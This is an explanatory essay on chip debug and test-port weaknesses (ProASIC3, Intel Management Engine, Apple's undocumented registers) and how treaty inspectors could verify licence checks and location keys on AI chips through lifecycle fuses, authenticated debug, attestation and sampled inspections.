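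Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) that this was false. They went through the instruction codes of the chip's JTAG port and measured the length of the register behind each one, as an inspector might do to look for undeclared functions. Many codes led to registers that Actel had not documented, and one function required a 128-bit key.

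Actel had protected that key well against attackers who analyse a chip's power consumption. Skorobogatov and Woods estimated that recovering it with standard equipment would take about 2,000 years, but they recovered it in about a day with a more sensitive measuring method of their own.

The key let them read the customer's secret configuration, replace the circuit the customer had installed, rewrite protected areas of memory and change registers that the factory had locked. They also recovered a configuration from a chip after erasing it, because flash cells keep faint traces of what they held.

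Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) reproduces a statement in which the researchers said the key was the same in every ProASIC3 and in three related product families. Because the function was part of the silicon, no update could remove it.

### The argument over the word "backdoor"

Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, denied the central claim, saying there was "no designed feature" that would let anyone get round a customer's security, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. It said it had disabled the internal test facility in all shipped devices, and that on a chip the customer had programmed, the facility could be opened only with the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that this protection depended on a special fuse that Microsemi didn't tell customers to set, and that they could also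 extract the passcode.

Skorobogatov and Woods reserved the word "backdoor" for a hidden function that gets round the chip's own security, and accepted that makers routinely leave undocumented test commands in their chips. They also found traces of the Actel chip's hidden function in the company's design software, which convinced them that Actel had put it in the chip deliberately.

Robert Graham disagreed in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). He accepted the discovery but thought Actel had probably kept a debugging feature and protected it with a key. He wrote that it was "open to interpretation" whether this was a security measure or a backdoor. He also thought it highly unlikely that a factory in China had added something so complex, although the first news reports had suggested this.

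The researchers said they had never blamed China. But an earlier letter to officials, which Skorobogatov published in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, was easy to misread because it described a chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". He wrote on the same page that Microsemi had since confirmed the function was the factory test interface.

That confirmation settles most of the argument. Actel deliberately built the entrance for testing, and it bypassed the customer's locks. The researchers' evidence doesn't show that Actel meant to use it against customers. Actel's claim that the configuration could not be read back is harder to excuse, and Graham later agreed with a reader who argued this. An inspector who relied on Actel's documents would have misjudged what the port could do, whatever Actel's motives.

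### A firmware flaw that opened the debug port

Most Intel computers contain a small second computer, the management engine, which has its own processor and operating system. It starts the main processor and can see almost everything that passes between that processor and other devices. Intel normally keeps the engine's debug port locked, and the normal way to unlock the engine is with a temporary token made for one machine. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel intended its processors' debugging mode only for hardware developers who had signed contracts with it.

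In 2017 Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies gained debug access to Intel's Management Engine without a token. They found a flaw in a program that the engine runs at start-up and used it to run their own code there. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* describes how that code could switch on a state called "red unlock", which opens JTAG access to every device in the chipset, including the engine's own processor. The researchers could then read the memory of all the engine's programs and control about 50 internal devices, few of which the main processor can reach.

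Ermolov and Goryachy opened the debug port without breaking its lock, because firmware inside Intel's Management Engine could unlock it. Similarly, a licence check on an AI chip might have no flaws in its circuitry and still depend on how well the firmware guarding the debug port is written.

Positive Technologies reported the flaw to Intel in June 2017, and Intel published a security advisory and an update in November. The flaw affected three generations of Core processors and several lines of Xeon server chips. Positive Technologies (2017) warned that the update didn't fully solve the problem, because anyone able to write to the memory that holds the engine's firmware could put the old version back, and the chip didn't check the version when it started.

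Ermolov, Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov went on to use red unlock to study Intel's microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor). Intel replied in 2020 that its security did not rely on hiding information behind red unlock. TechRadar's *Intel may have just shed its most intimate CPU secrets* quotes Intel saying that the private key for authenticating microcode "does not reside in the silicon". A licensing authority's signing key would also stay off the chip, so an owner who read the whole chip still couldn't issue licences.

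Other keys have to be on the chip. Intel's SGX sets aside memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read, and lets a remote party check that a genuine Intel chip is running a particular program. This check resembles the one a location server would make, and relies on secrets that Intel stores in the chip's fuses.

In August 2024 a Positive Technologies researcher claimed to have extracted two of the root keys behind SGX. Intel (2024) answered that the researchers had physical access to the machines, which lacked the latest updates and the recommended write protection that computer makers are supposed to switch on at the end of manufacturing. The next claim concerned the Apollo Lake chip family, and this time the researchers said they hadn't needed the old flaws. According to Intel (2025), the maker of that machine had skipped the end-of-manufacturing step.

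Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed* explains why one of these keys, the fuse encryption key, matters. The key protects the root keys on their way from the facility that generates them to the chip factory, and is meant to keep them unreadable if someone later extracts the fuse contents from a finished chip. Anyone who has it can therefore decrypt root keys extracted from the fuses.

The most recent claim came on 31 March 2026, nearly nine years after Positive Technologies reported the original flaw, when a researcher said he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) called this an extension of earlier work and again pointed to physical access, missing updates and missing write protection. Intel also changed its attestation records for the first affected platform to refer to an updated security advisory.

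### Apple registers that no software used

In the third case, attackers rather than researchers broke into iPhones belonging to staff of the Russian security company Kaspersky, which named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the user did not have to open, and it used four flaws that Apple had not yet fixed. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who investigated it for Kaspersky, called it the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen.

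The iPhone's operating system keeps tables that set which program may use which part of memory. On recent models, the hardware protects these tables even from an attacker who has taken over the core of the operating system. In one step, the attackers got past this protection by sending data, along with the right check value, through registers on the chip that Apple had not documented. The data went straight into memory, and the attackers did not have to extract any key.

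Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for debugging or testing, or that it was there by mistake. Some of the registers the attackers used turned out to be standard debug registers for the graphics coprocessor. In January 2024 Larin and colleagues revised their guess after the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognised the check value as an error-correcting code, used to detect and repair faulty bits in memory. They concluded that the feature gives direct access to the chip's cache, its fast internal memory.

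The check value had only 20 bits, so its protection depended mainly on keeping the calculation secret. Larin and colleagues could not find out how the attackers had learned the calculation. Apple's firmware and published source code contained no reference to the main registers. The M1 chip in Mac computers has the same feature, but macOS never used the registers while Larin monitored them.

Apple blocked the route with a software update that added the registers' addresses to a list the operating system checks before letting software reach a piece of hardware. The update also obscured the labels that would have explained what the registers were. The registers are still on the chips already sold, so protection depends on the software block.

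### What the cases have in common

| | ProASIC3 | Intel management engine | Apple chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the access | Factory testing | Debugging by Intel and its partners | Probably debugging the cache |
| Barrier | A key shared by whole product families | A token for one machine | Secrecy and a 20-bit check value |
| Way in | Measuring a chip's power consumption | A flaw in the firmware | A message, then several software flaws |
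| Result | Reading and replacing the customer's circuit | Control of the chipset, and later keys | Getting past memory protection |
| Maker's remedy | New silicon needed | Update that an attacker can undo | Update that blocks the registers |

In all three cases, a function the maker used during design or production was still usable after the chip was sold. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, lists the general problem as CWE-1191, "On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control". It covers chips that don't properly check whether someone at the physical test port has permission to use it. The Apple registers don't quite fit this description, because the attackers reached them through software.

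Only the ProASIC3 had one key for many chips. Intel's tokens were specific to one machine, and the Apple registers needed no key. But in both cases a single discovery worked on many chips, because they had the same firmware flaw or the same registers. A regulator should require every chip to have its own key for location verification, but that would not be enough if a shared flaw let an owner skip the key check.

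Poor documentation is also a less reliable sign than the three cases suggest. Intel has openly described its Direct Connect Interface, which gives developers access to the processor's JTAG circuits through an ordinary USB port. Yet an Intel advisory reproduced in Firmware Security's *INTEL-SA-00127* says that the settings restricting the interface on several Xeon server processors could let someone with limited physical access obtain secrets from the machine.

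Secrecy makes such weaknesses harder for outsiders to find. Skorobogatov and Woods put the time to scan a chip like the ProASIC3 at two weeks, so an inspectorate could scan a few samples of each model. The same search would probably have missed the Apple registers, because software reaches them through memory addresses and not through JTAG instructions. Larin and colleagues searched the firmware for them and found nothing. A complete reference netlist would have included the registers, but a reviewer would still have had to notice that they bypassed the memory protection.

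These cases show how test access can lead to a break-in, but not how often it does, because researchers mostly publish papers about the ports they manage to open.

### Physical access and the owner as adversary

Chip makers and sceptics often reply that these attacks need physical access to the chip and rare skills. Graham pointed out that hacking through a JTAG port requires physical control of the device, and Intel has said much the same in response to each claim about its keys. This is a good answer for most customers. A bank worried about criminals on the internet can lock its server room, and a burglar who got in would be unlikely to have power-analysis equipment.

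Attackers do not always need physical access. Those behind Operation Triangulation never touched the phones. Even a JTAG port may be reachable remotely if another component on the board can drive it. An engineer commenting on Schneier's post wrote that his company always connected the JTAG port of its reconfigurable chips to a microcontroller so that customers could update the firmware over a network, and that this made the product easier to hack.

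A physical access requirement does not protect a chip against its own owner. The owner of an AI data centre has both the machines and the administrator passwords. An owner can meet two of the three conditions that Intel listed in 2024 and 2026, physical possession and old firmware. To meet the third, missing write protection, the owner has to find or buy machines whose maker left it off. Intel's answer relies on the owner wanting the protection to work.

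Chip makers sometimes explicitly exclude such an owner from the attackers they defend against. Two research teams attacked SGX by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory. Intel said this was outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to issue a vulnerability notice. That limit is defensible for a commercial product, but a treaty that relied on the same keys would need protection against this kind of attacker.

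Lack of expertise remains a barrier for a small smuggler, but much less so for a state, which can hire specialists and needs them mostly for the first chip. If each of 10,000 chips has its own key, and extracting one takes a day, as it did with ProASIC3, the work takes 27 years, or about 100 days with a hundred sets of equipment. (Skorobogatov and Woods expected better equipment to cut their day to hours or even minutes, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the longer figure.)

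An attack that needs physical access also takes more work if the owner has to repeat it. The owner may have to replace a chip's firmware or configuration only once, but would have to rewrite a licence counter each time it ran out, which would be about every half day in Petrie's design. If reconnecting to each chip took a minute, refilling 10,000 chips twice a day would take 333 hours of work daily, or more than 40 people on eight-hour shifts. Automating this would be much easier on a board whose management controller can drive the chip's JTAG port, like the accelerator card described earlier.

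## Giving inspectors test access without leaving it open to others

A maker could prevent most of these break-ins by shutting off the test access before selling the chip, but that would shut out inspectors too. The conflict comes down to a short argument:

1. To check a governance circuit, an inspector needs access to it.
2. That access exposes the circuit's keys and lets a tester change its contents.
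3. Sound security practice therefore closes the access before the maker sells the chip.
4. So an inspector who picks up a finished chip finds the access closed.

Each step is roughly right, but each has exceptions that an inspector could use.

Inspectors don't need test access for every check. An inspector can find out whether a chip stops without a licence by letting the licence lapse, which exposes nothing. But that test can't check two redundant counters separately, so the inspector needs test access for that.

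Test access can expose a key only while the chip holds one. A chip straight off the production line has no location-verification key and no licence, so scanning it reveals its design but no secrets. The same is true of a chip that erases its keys before it opens its test circuits.

Before sale, some chip makers restrict test access by blowing a fuse, which can't be undone, and others add a lock that anyone with the right key can open.

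A locked chip usually still allows some test access. Microchip's *Secure Debug* describes a microcontroller whose lock disables external debugging and programming but leaves boundary scan working if the JTAG port is on. An inspector could then read the chip's pins, but not a licence counter inside it.

### Closing the access with fuses

A chip's lifecycle state determines which test and debug functions it still allows. Makers usually store the state in one-time fuses, which a tester can switch only once, so a chip can only move forward through its states.

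OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, publishes its states in full. According to its *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification*, the circuit that manages them has already been sent for manufacture in the Earl Grey chip. The table simplifies the rules in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*. A chip in any state can also be scrapped, which permanently disables it.

| State | Scan tests | Debugging | Software runs | Where it can go next |
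|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | No | No | Test, with a token common to all chips |
| Test, unlocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any later state, mostly with a token |
| Test, locked for transport | No | No | No | Unlocked test, development or production, with a token |
| Development | No | Yes | Yes | Return, with the chip's own token |
| Production | No | No | Yes | Return, with the chip's own token |
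| Production end | No | No | Yes | Nowhere |
| Return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |

While a chip is in the test state, the hardware prevents anyone from storing certain root secrets in it. By the time the chip holds those secrets, it has left the test state and scan no longer works.

A faulty chip that a customer sends back is harder to handle, because the maker needs scan to diagnose it but the chip holds secrets. OpenTitan has a return state for this. To enter it, the maker needs a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases everything the owner had stored in flash memory. The chip also uses its lifecycle state to calculate its keys, so the keys change when it enters the return state. This stops the maker from opening a customer's chip and posing as the customer. It would not help if the scan chains reached the root secret, since anyone who read that could calculate the keys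 for the production state.

These rules would suit location verification, because a smuggler who got a chip into the return state would lose the key needed to answer the location server. They suit inspectors less well, because a chip in the return state can never go back to production, which means an inspector can scan only chips that someone is willing to lose. The maker can prevent even those scans by shipping chips in the production-end state, so a law that relies on scanning finished chips would have to forbid shipping them in that state.

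The signals that carry these permissions around the chip also need protection. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, each is four bits wide, and only the value 1010 switches a function on. An attacker who used a voltage glitch to force all four wires to 0 or all to 1 would leave the function off.

### Unlocking a chip in service

Authenticated debug keeps the port closed by default but lets an authorised person open it. Silicon Labs uses it on the SiWx917, a wireless chip. To open a JTAG port, a person first asks the chip for a random number. The holder of the private key that signs the chip's firmware then makes a token containing that number and a code for the port. The chip checks the token when it restarts. Because the number is new for each request and tied to one chip, a stolen token is of little use elsewhere.

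OpenTitan's designers decided against any temporary unlocking in production. It would have required the chip to limit each unlock by time and number of restarts, and to store a record of both. Their main objection was that an outsider could take over an unlocked chip without the chip's own processor detecting it.

The industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra, a security block that designers build into larger chips. The group specifies that Caliptra erases its key store before its JTAG port opens, and replaces the secret that identifies the device with a publicly known debug value. Anyone who takes over the unlocked block therefore finds no real keys. The owner has to power the chip off and on to lock it again.

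Caliptra can be unlocked without powering off. If the rest of the chip also kept the contents of its flip-flops, an inspector could let a licence lapse, unlock the chip and take a snapshot of those contents. Many chips prevent this kind of snapshot by erasing everything when they change mode. Silicon Labs' method also prevents it, because the chip has to restart before it unlocks.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes up to eight unlock levels, each with its own privileges, which a person opens with a digital signature. On an unlocked production chip, scan tests can't reach Caliptra, but they can reach the rest of the chip if its designer allows this. Caliptra's own test circuits open only during early testing and in the return state. A designer could therefore put the location-verification key inside Caliptra and the licence check outside it, and give inspectors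 a level that opens only the licence check.

Inspectors would have to arrange for a level before the factory sets and locks the fuses that identify the unlocking keys, which happens during manufacturing. The guide is also only advice, and a product can use the Caliptra name without following it.

The private unlocking key would be a target for theft because it could open every chip that accepts it. Taking a chip apart would not reveal it, unlike the ProASIC3's shared key, but someone might steal it in a burglary or bribe an official for it. A regulator could require two signatures, one from the maker and one from the inspectorate, so that neither could open a chip alone. Caliptra already requires both the maker and the owner to sign firmware.

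### What smartcard makers have to do

Smartcard chips are the closest existing parallel, because the cardholder can gain by breaking the chip's security, for example to raise the card's balance. Independent laboratories check these chips against a protection profile, a standard list of security requirements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has certified the current one, the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025) by Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales.

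The profile treats abuse of test functions after delivery as a separate threat. A maker may limit what these functions can do, who can use them, or both, without having to disable them. The profile gives passwords, removal and fuses as examples. Laboratories then have to analyse how well the limits work, assuming highly capable attackers. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), an announcement by the European trade association that issued the profile, adds that makers can now have these limits evaluated at a higher level of assurance.

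An inspector's login could probably fit these rules, since a password is an accepted barrier. But under the policy, using the test functions after delivery must also not reveal substantial information about how the security circuits are built, if that could help other attacks. An inspector of a licence check wants that information. A regulator who copied the smartcard rules would need to add an exception for inspectors and say how a laboratory should evaluate it.

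### Five ways to check anyway

| Method | Findings it can support | What it exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test before keys are loaded | Present and correct, on every chip | The design | Inspectors and machine time at each test site |
| Scanning sampled chips, then destroying them | Present and correct; in force, if the inspector lets the licence lapse first | The design and one chip's secrets | The chips |
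| Signed tests that return a verdict | Correct, if the verdict is honest | About one bit per test | Test circuits built in for the purpose |
| Inspector-keyed self-test | Something on the chip computes the right function | One signature per test | Changes to the chip's self-test |
| Attestation | Which firmware runs and whether test access is closed | Very little | Low, if the chip already supports it |

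Here "present" always means within the limits of electrical tests, which a complete spare copy of the licence check would pass.

#### Testing before the keys exist

In the sequence that CHIPS Alliance suggests, a tester moves the blank chip into its test state, runs the usual tests, and writes the tokens for later states into fuses. After more tests, the chip moves to a manufacturing state, where it receives its device secret. It then gets an identity certificate and enters production. An inspector could run scan patterns with full access during the test state, when the chip holds little worth stealing except its design. Scan access ends when the chip moves to the manufacturing state, before it receives the device secret.

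The tests take a modest amount of machine time. On the imaginary chip with 10 billion gates, a hundred uncompressed patterns take about 160 seconds, so testing 10,000 chips would occupy one machine for about 444 hours. Patterns that go only to the core with the licence check would take far less time.

The weakness is that everything the owner cares about happens after the test. The test cannot detect a connection that works only in test mode, or a fuse that the maker blows between the test and production. Someone could also swap the chips after the inspector leaves, so the inspector needs a way to recognise each tested chip later.

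#### Sacrificing a few chips

Sampling from finished stock avoids the risk that the tested chip differs from the ones sold. The order of the tests matters, because opening the chip destroys some of the evidence. The inspector first runs the chip in normal mode and lets its licence lapse. The inspector then asks the maker for the token that opens the chip, scans it, and sends it to a laboratory to photograph the relevant layers.

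If a chip costs $30,000, a sample of 22 costs $660,000, or 0.22 per cent of the price of a batch of 10,000. That would be affordable for a treaty. The larger sample of 230, meant to catch cheating that affects only one chip in a hundred, would cost $6.9 million.

Destroying the chips also protects the owner, since nobody can frame them with a copied key that the authority has already removed from its list. The method relies on each chip having its own secrets.

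#### Tests that return only a verdict

Intel already lets customers run scan tests on processors in service without giving them the contents of the scan chains. The Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* describes how it works:

1. Intel supplies files of test patterns, a separate set for each version of a processor.
2. The driver first loads a list of hashes, short fingerprints of the test data, and then the tests themselves.
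3. The processor authenticates the tests piece by piece. Tony Luck, an Intel engineer who posted driver code in 2022, wrote that each authenticated piece goes automatically into secured memory.
4. One core stops its ordinary work for up to 200 milliseconds while the tests run.
5. The core goes back to what it was doing, and the driver reports "pass", "fail" or "untested", plus a short status code.

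A newer type of test runs the same suite that Intel uses in its factory, so closing the scan chains to outsiders doesn't have to end factory-grade testing.

Authentication is essential because even a one-bit verdict leaks information. Suppose an owner could write tests that reach a 128-bit key. The first test could check whether the first bit is 1, the next whether the second bit is 1, and so on. At 200 milliseconds each, 128 tests would reveal the whole key in about 26 seconds.

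An inspectorate couldn't adopt Intel's system unchanged. Intel notes that some models in its fifth generation of Xeon server processors don't support the feature. The tests cover processor cores, which they isolate from everything else, so they would miss a licence check outside the tested area and the wires connecting it to the compute units. The tests also come only from Intel. For a treaty, the inspectorate would want to write its own tests and have the maker countersign them after checking that they don't read out secrets.

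The verdict also reaches the inspector through the owner's operating system, which the owner could alter to print "pass" every time. To prevent this, the chip could sign the verdict together with a random number from the inspector. Signing would not catch a chip designed to always report a pass, so the inspector should mix in some tests with deliberately wrong expected answers.

A test of a licence counter has to load 0 and 1 into the counter and then restore the old value. While the test runs, the chip's stored copy of that value needs as much protection as the counter, since changing the copy would alter the licence.

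An inspector-keyed self-test starts from a value that nobody knew when the foundry made the chip, and it returns a signature, not just a verdict. The signature makes the test harder to fake but reveals more if the inspector can choose the starting values freely. To prevent either side from choosing the starting value, the inspectorate and the maker could each commit to a random number before seeing the other's, then start the test from a combination of the two.

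#### Attestation instead of a test

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a report on its condition. Caliptra uses a chain of certificates, starting with one the maker signs for the chip's permanent identity. That identity certifies a second key, which certifies the first piece of firmware, and so on up to the running software. Each time it starts, the chip records its lifecycle state, whether debugging is locked, and hashes of its firmware.

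The inspector sends a fresh random number and gets back a signed report containing it, along with the chip's certificates. If the signatures are valid, a chip with that identity produced the report after the inspector sent the number. One of the certificates carries a warning flag if the chip's debugging is unlocked. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, once an owner releases a chip, its attestation shows that it has no assigned owner. This could help an inspector follow resales.

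Attestation is valuable because a firmware change can disable a licence check at any time after an inspection. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra also keeps a record of every firmware version run since the chip was last powered on, so an inspector can tell that a forbidden version ran even if the owner has since replaced it. But the record starts again when the chip is powered off, so an owner could run the forbidden version overnight and restart the chip before a morning check. The inspectorate would have to request attestations often and at random times, and investigate unexplained restarts.

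Attestation fingerprints cover firmware and settings, not gates, so a chip whose enable line isn't connected to anything would give the same report as a sound one. An owner who has extracted a chip's signing keys can also forge the report, which is why the claims about Intel's root keys matter. Attestation therefore adds little to the finding that the circuit is present, and it depends on other evidence that the key store is sound.

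### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a treaty requires AI chips to have a licence check and a location-verification key. A company designs such a chip, a foundry in another country makes 10,000, and a data-centre operator buys them all. The inspectorate's engineers come from both sides of the treaty.

The designer first deposits the reference netlist, the order of the scan cells and a list of every test command. The designer could hide an override in the netlist, so the inspectors use their own software to trace backwards from every point where a job can start, and ask about anything unexpected. The designer could also send the foundry a different design, so the inspectors get the layout directly from the foundry and check that it matches the netlist, as chip designers routinely do themselves. The layout check fails if the designer and the foundry collude.

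The inspectorate writes the test patterns itself. They include tests of the licence counter at 0 and 1, each redundant counter on its own, and both ends of every branch of the enable line. A staff member could leak the patterns, so the inspectors generate the random part of the test from a starting value they draw on the day of the inspection.

At the test site, the main risk is the factory's test machine, which belongs to the foundry or a contractor. Its software already holds the expected responses and could report a pass for a chip it never tested. The inspectors therefore ask for the raw responses and compare them on their own computer. They also slip in a few chips they know to be defective, because a machine that replayed the expected responses would pass those too. This would not expose software that faked responses only for chips lacking the licence check, so the inspectors retest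 some packaged chips with their own adapter on the JTAG pins.

The maker has reason to worry that the adapter could record more of the design than the two sides agreed. The inspectors could bring ten adapters of the same design and let the maker choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had tampered with one, the maker would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

After the tests, each chip receives its device secret. Caliptra lets the random value behind it come from the chip's own random number generator, an outside machine, or a combination of the two. If an outside machine supplies the whole value, whoever runs the machine can keep a copy and later impersonate the chip from anywhere. If the chip supplies it all, a foundry that has tampered with the generator might be able to guess it. Combining the two is probably safest, with the inspectorate supplying the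 outside part. A thief would then need both parts, as long as the chip mixes them properly.

The chip derives its identity key from this secret and requests a certificate. The maker signs the certificate, and the inspectorate adds its own signature only if it has just seen the chip pass. The maker might try to slip in a request from an untested chip, so the inspectors sign while the chip is still in the test machine. This gives them a list of 10,000 identities, which they can use to recognise tested chips later.

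Eight months later, inspectors arrive at the data centre without warning and draw 22 chip identities from the list. To keep the operator from substituting other chips, they have each one sign a random number with its certified key while connected directly to their equipment. They check that each chip is in the production state with debugging locked. They let the licences lapse while the operator's own jobs run, and confirm that output and power use both drop.

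The 22 chips then go to a laboratory, and the operator gets replacements. The maker supplies a return token for each chip, which erases the keys and opens the scan chains, and the inspectors run new test patterns. This step gives the maker a last chance to cheat, because the token could also connect the test access to a spare copy of the licence check, and no electrical test would detect this. The inspectors therefore have two of the chips photographed layer by layer around the licence check and compare the pictures with the layout.

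If one chip in 22 returns a wrong bit, the inspectors first repeat the test, in case of a bad contact. If the error stays, they should suspect tampering, because accidental damage to a block as small as Petrie's would be extremely rare. If all 22 return the same wrong bit, the likely causes are an outdated file, a late design change that nobody reported, or altered masks. The designer may explain and submit a corrected file. The inspectors then write new patterns and, before running them, use the corrected file to predict the results. If the correction is honest, the results should match every prediction.

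### Trusting hardware that the other side made

Studies of AI verification have reached similar conclusions about how far to trust a chip's own security features. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare six ways of verifying a treaty in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. They expect features built into AI chips to offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing. But they also list "severe security challenges", such as untrusted suppliers, and warn that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

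Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes one step in the inspection above, deciding whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design. An engineer could probably do this by hand for one small block, but not for a whole AI chip. They also call for thoroughly vetted open-source designs for on-chip security. OpenTitan and Caliptra are a start, although publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it.

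One alternative is to move the checking off the AI chip. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would record the data passing between AI chips, and sensors that would measure power. These could be added to chips already in use, though the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade both on-chip and off-chip methods until research has made substantial progress.

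Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

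Someone would still have to inspect the verification hardware, but it would be easier to inspect than an AI chip. A small device can have a published design, no trade secrets and test access that stays open until both sides seal it. Each side could buy hundreds and destroy most of them in inspection. The AI chip's owner would also have less reason to object, because inspectors would never need to scan the chip that handles the owner's data. However, a device beside the chip can report unlicensed work but can't stop it unless it also controls something the chip needs, such as its power or network connection.
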